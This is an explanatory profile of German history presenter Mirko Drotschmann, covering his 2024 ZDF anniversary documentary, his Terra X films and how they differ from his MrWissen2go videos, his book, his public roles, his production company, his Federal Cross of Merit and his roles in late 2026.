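In 2024 ZDF marked the Federal Republic's 75th anniversary with "75 Jahre Deutschland: Der große Test mit Mirko Drotschmann" ("75 years of Germany: the big test with Mirko Drotschmann"). It aired on Tuesday 21 May at 8.15 pm, two days before the anniversary of the constitution, and was available in ZDF's streaming library a day earlier.

For the film, he asked people in the street about German history since 1949. One of the hard questions was how many people moved from West Germany to communist East Germany between 1949 and 1989, the opposite direction to the one most people think of. The answer is about half a million, and he admitted in the ZDF interview about the film that he would not have known it either. He enjoyed watching people reason their way towards an answer.

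He concluded that Germans know "quite a lot", but less about distant events and complicated figures. Street interviews can't really support a conclusion about the whole country, because the people who stop for a camera are not a representative sample and an editor chooses which answers to show. The format works better as a way to get viewers to test themselves.

He also interviewed witnesses and well-known people. The musicians Wolf Biermann and Peter Maffay impressed him most. East Germany stripped Biermann, a songwriter, of his citizenship, and Maffay, a West German rock singer, had a hit with a song by the East German band Karat. Drotschmann conceded that viewers might not expect Maffay in a documentary about 75 years of Germany. But the story of a song crossing the border is an easy introduction to the country's division, much like the everyday examples in Drotschmann's own videos.

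Drotschmann already knew most of the filming locations. The exception was Friedland, a transit camp that has taken in refugees, expellees and returning prisoners since 1945. Some of his relatives had probably passed through it after leaving the former German territories in the east, and he found the visit moving. At the Brandenburg Gate, visiting school classes recognised him, and people kept jumping into the shot behind him.

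### Was die Welt am Laufen hält

His most recent known work for Terra X covers technology and the economy as well as history. "Was die Welt am Laufen hält" ("what keeps the world running") began as three films about energy, communication and mobility, according to *TerraX : Was die Welt am Laufen hält*, a portfolio page by a designer who worked on them. The designer's animations explained topics such as how uranium decays and how a steam locomotive works. Drotschmann may have presented all three films, but the designer describes only their subjects.

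Drotschmann did present the new episode that Hilz previewed on 12 August 2026, which covers how the world of work has changed and the problems it faces today. This topic is closer to MrWissen2go than Caesar's murder is, because the episode uses history to explain something viewers are living through.

### How a commissioned film differs from his own videos

About 60 per cent of Terra X films are commissions, according to ZDF Studios, meaning that ZDF pays a production company to make the film and has a say in its content. ZDF makes another 10 per cent itself, and the rest are co-productions and purchases. On Terra X, several people therefore share the decisions that Drotschmann makes alone when he films MrWissen2go in his basement.

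A presenter normally joins a film that already has a subject, a budget and a director. Given his background, Drotschmann probably rewrites his lines or suggests changes, but he has not said in interviews how much influence he has. It would be wrong to treat a Terra X script as his own view, although one can treat a MrWissen2go script that way.

In the ZDF interview, Drotschmann said that history works very well when told as a story, and he recommended bringing objects into lessons and visiting historical places. One of his own teachers told anecdotes and had the class act out scenes. Timefreeze does something similar with actors, and its television budget pays for things he could not afford when he worked in a basement.

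Funders also expect a certain style. ZDF Studios told producers that today's best documentaries are "highly-dramatised narratives" with structure and editing at the level of feature films. Drotschmann has said that he does not want to manipulate people with emotional pictures. He can leave such pictures out of his own videos, but in a commissioned film the director and the editor choose the pictures and the music, and he has to rely on their judgement or argue with them. He is not against drama as such, and has attributed the success of his YouTube videos partly to their compactness and "a certain dramaturgy".

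Commissioned films also have advantages for accuracy. More people read the script than on MrWissen2go, where Drotschmann does most of the checking himself, and viewers hear directly from experts on screen.

### His book and other public work

Drotschmann wrote the book *Verrückte Geschichte: Absurdes, Lustiges und Unglaubliches aus der Vergangenheit* ("Crazy history: absurd, funny and unbelievable things from the past"). It was out by April 2019, when Wissen mentioned it as a sign of his interest in history. Judging by the subtitle, it covers curiosities more than the school topics that made his channel popular.

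It is the only title under his name in VIAF's *Drotschmann, Mirko 1986-*, a record that combines data from national libraries. Such records are often slow to include new books, so he may have written others since. The short profiles of him by Wissen, Drotschmann and Carrapatoso and TU Dortmund University do not mention a podcast, but they leave out much else.

In 2019 he was also a member of the Landesrat für digitale Entwicklung und Kultur, a cross-party state council on digital development and culture. Wissen did not name the state, but it was most likely Rhineland-Palatinate, where Drotschmann works. Such councils advise a government and do not make decisions, so his seat gave him little power. But it put him close to a state government while he was reporting on politics, which would have been a good reason to mention it in any video about that government's digital policy.

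He also hosts events, including one on autonomous flying in November 2019 at the Technik Museum Sinsheim, a museum of cars and aircraft. It was the first in a series called #techourfuture. Afterwards he told TRANSFER Magazine that people are fairly open to new kinds of transport but much warier of new medicine, such as 3D-printed organs. Asked which technology he would most like to see, he chose cheap ways to provide water and food. He had seen people in Kenya walk for miles to fetch water.

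His lectures are mainly about his own work. He spoke at re:publica in 2016 and at Heidelberg University in 2025. His lecture in Dortmund on 13 January 2026 filled the hall. It was part of Die Wissensmacher ("the knowledge makers"), a series that the science journalists at Dortmund's university have run since 2003. They bring in about a dozen media experts each winter, mostly for journalism students.

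### His production company

objektiv media, the company that he was managing when TRANSFER Magazine interviewed him, is in Nierstein, a small town on the Rhine south of Mainz. ZDF and funk's central office are both in Mainz, which makes it a convenient place for a company that works for broadcasters.

The company has also made web material for Terra X, so Drotschmann has worked for the brand both as a presenter and as head of a supplier. Well-known presenters in German television often have their own production companies, but the arrangement gives him closer financial ties to ZDF than a viewer would guess from seeing him on screen. He is the company's managing director, but it is unclear whether he owns any of it.

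### The Federal Cross of Merit

In 2023 Drotschmann received the Bundesverdienstkreuz am Bande (Cross of Merit on Ribbon), one of the lower classes of the Order of Merit. The Federal President awards the order, which is Germany's only general state honour and carries no prize money.

He collected the award at Schloss Bellevue, the president's official residence in Berlin. In the ZDF interview, he said he had not been able to believe the letter and still could not believe it while sitting in the palace. He called the award a great honour and an obligation.

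ZDF did not report the official reason for the award. The obvious one is Drotschmann's work explaining history and politics to young people, and #YouGeHa, his 2015 campaign against hatred, may also have counted. The order honours individuals, so the award is for him rather than for MrWissen2go or its team.

State honours are slightly awkward for political journalists, who are supposed to keep their distance from the state. The problem is smaller here because the president's role is largely ceremonial. Drotschmann still criticised pandemic policy in 2026, after receiving the cross.

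The Cross of Merit is the only award he has confirmed in his longer interviews, but those interviews are about his work and hardly cover prizes, so he may well have others. Prizes for online video often go to a channel or its whole team, and many lists of awards mix wins with nominations. Any longer list of his awards would need checking against the juries' announcements.

### His roles in late 2026

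Drotschmann has fewer employers now than in his twenties but still does several jobs at once. His work for logo! appears to be over. In January 2026, TU Dortmund University did not mention MDR or the state council among his roles. ZDF still promotes MrWissen2go by promising that he explains everything in the news that people never quite understand.

| Role | Most recent evidence |
|---|---|
| Presenter for Terra X | Hilz previewed his episode on the history of work in August 2026. |
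| Host and writer of MrWissen2go | ZDF still had a page for the channel on its streaming site in November 2026. |
| Host of MrWissen2go Geschichte | He described his work with its writers in Dortmund in January 2026. |
| Producer of web videos | TU Dortmund University introduced him as one in January 2026. |
| Managing director of objektiv media | TRANSFER Magazine gave him this title after the event in November 2019, so it may be out of date. |
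| Public speaker | He lectured in Heidelberg in May 2025 and in Dortmund in January 2026. |
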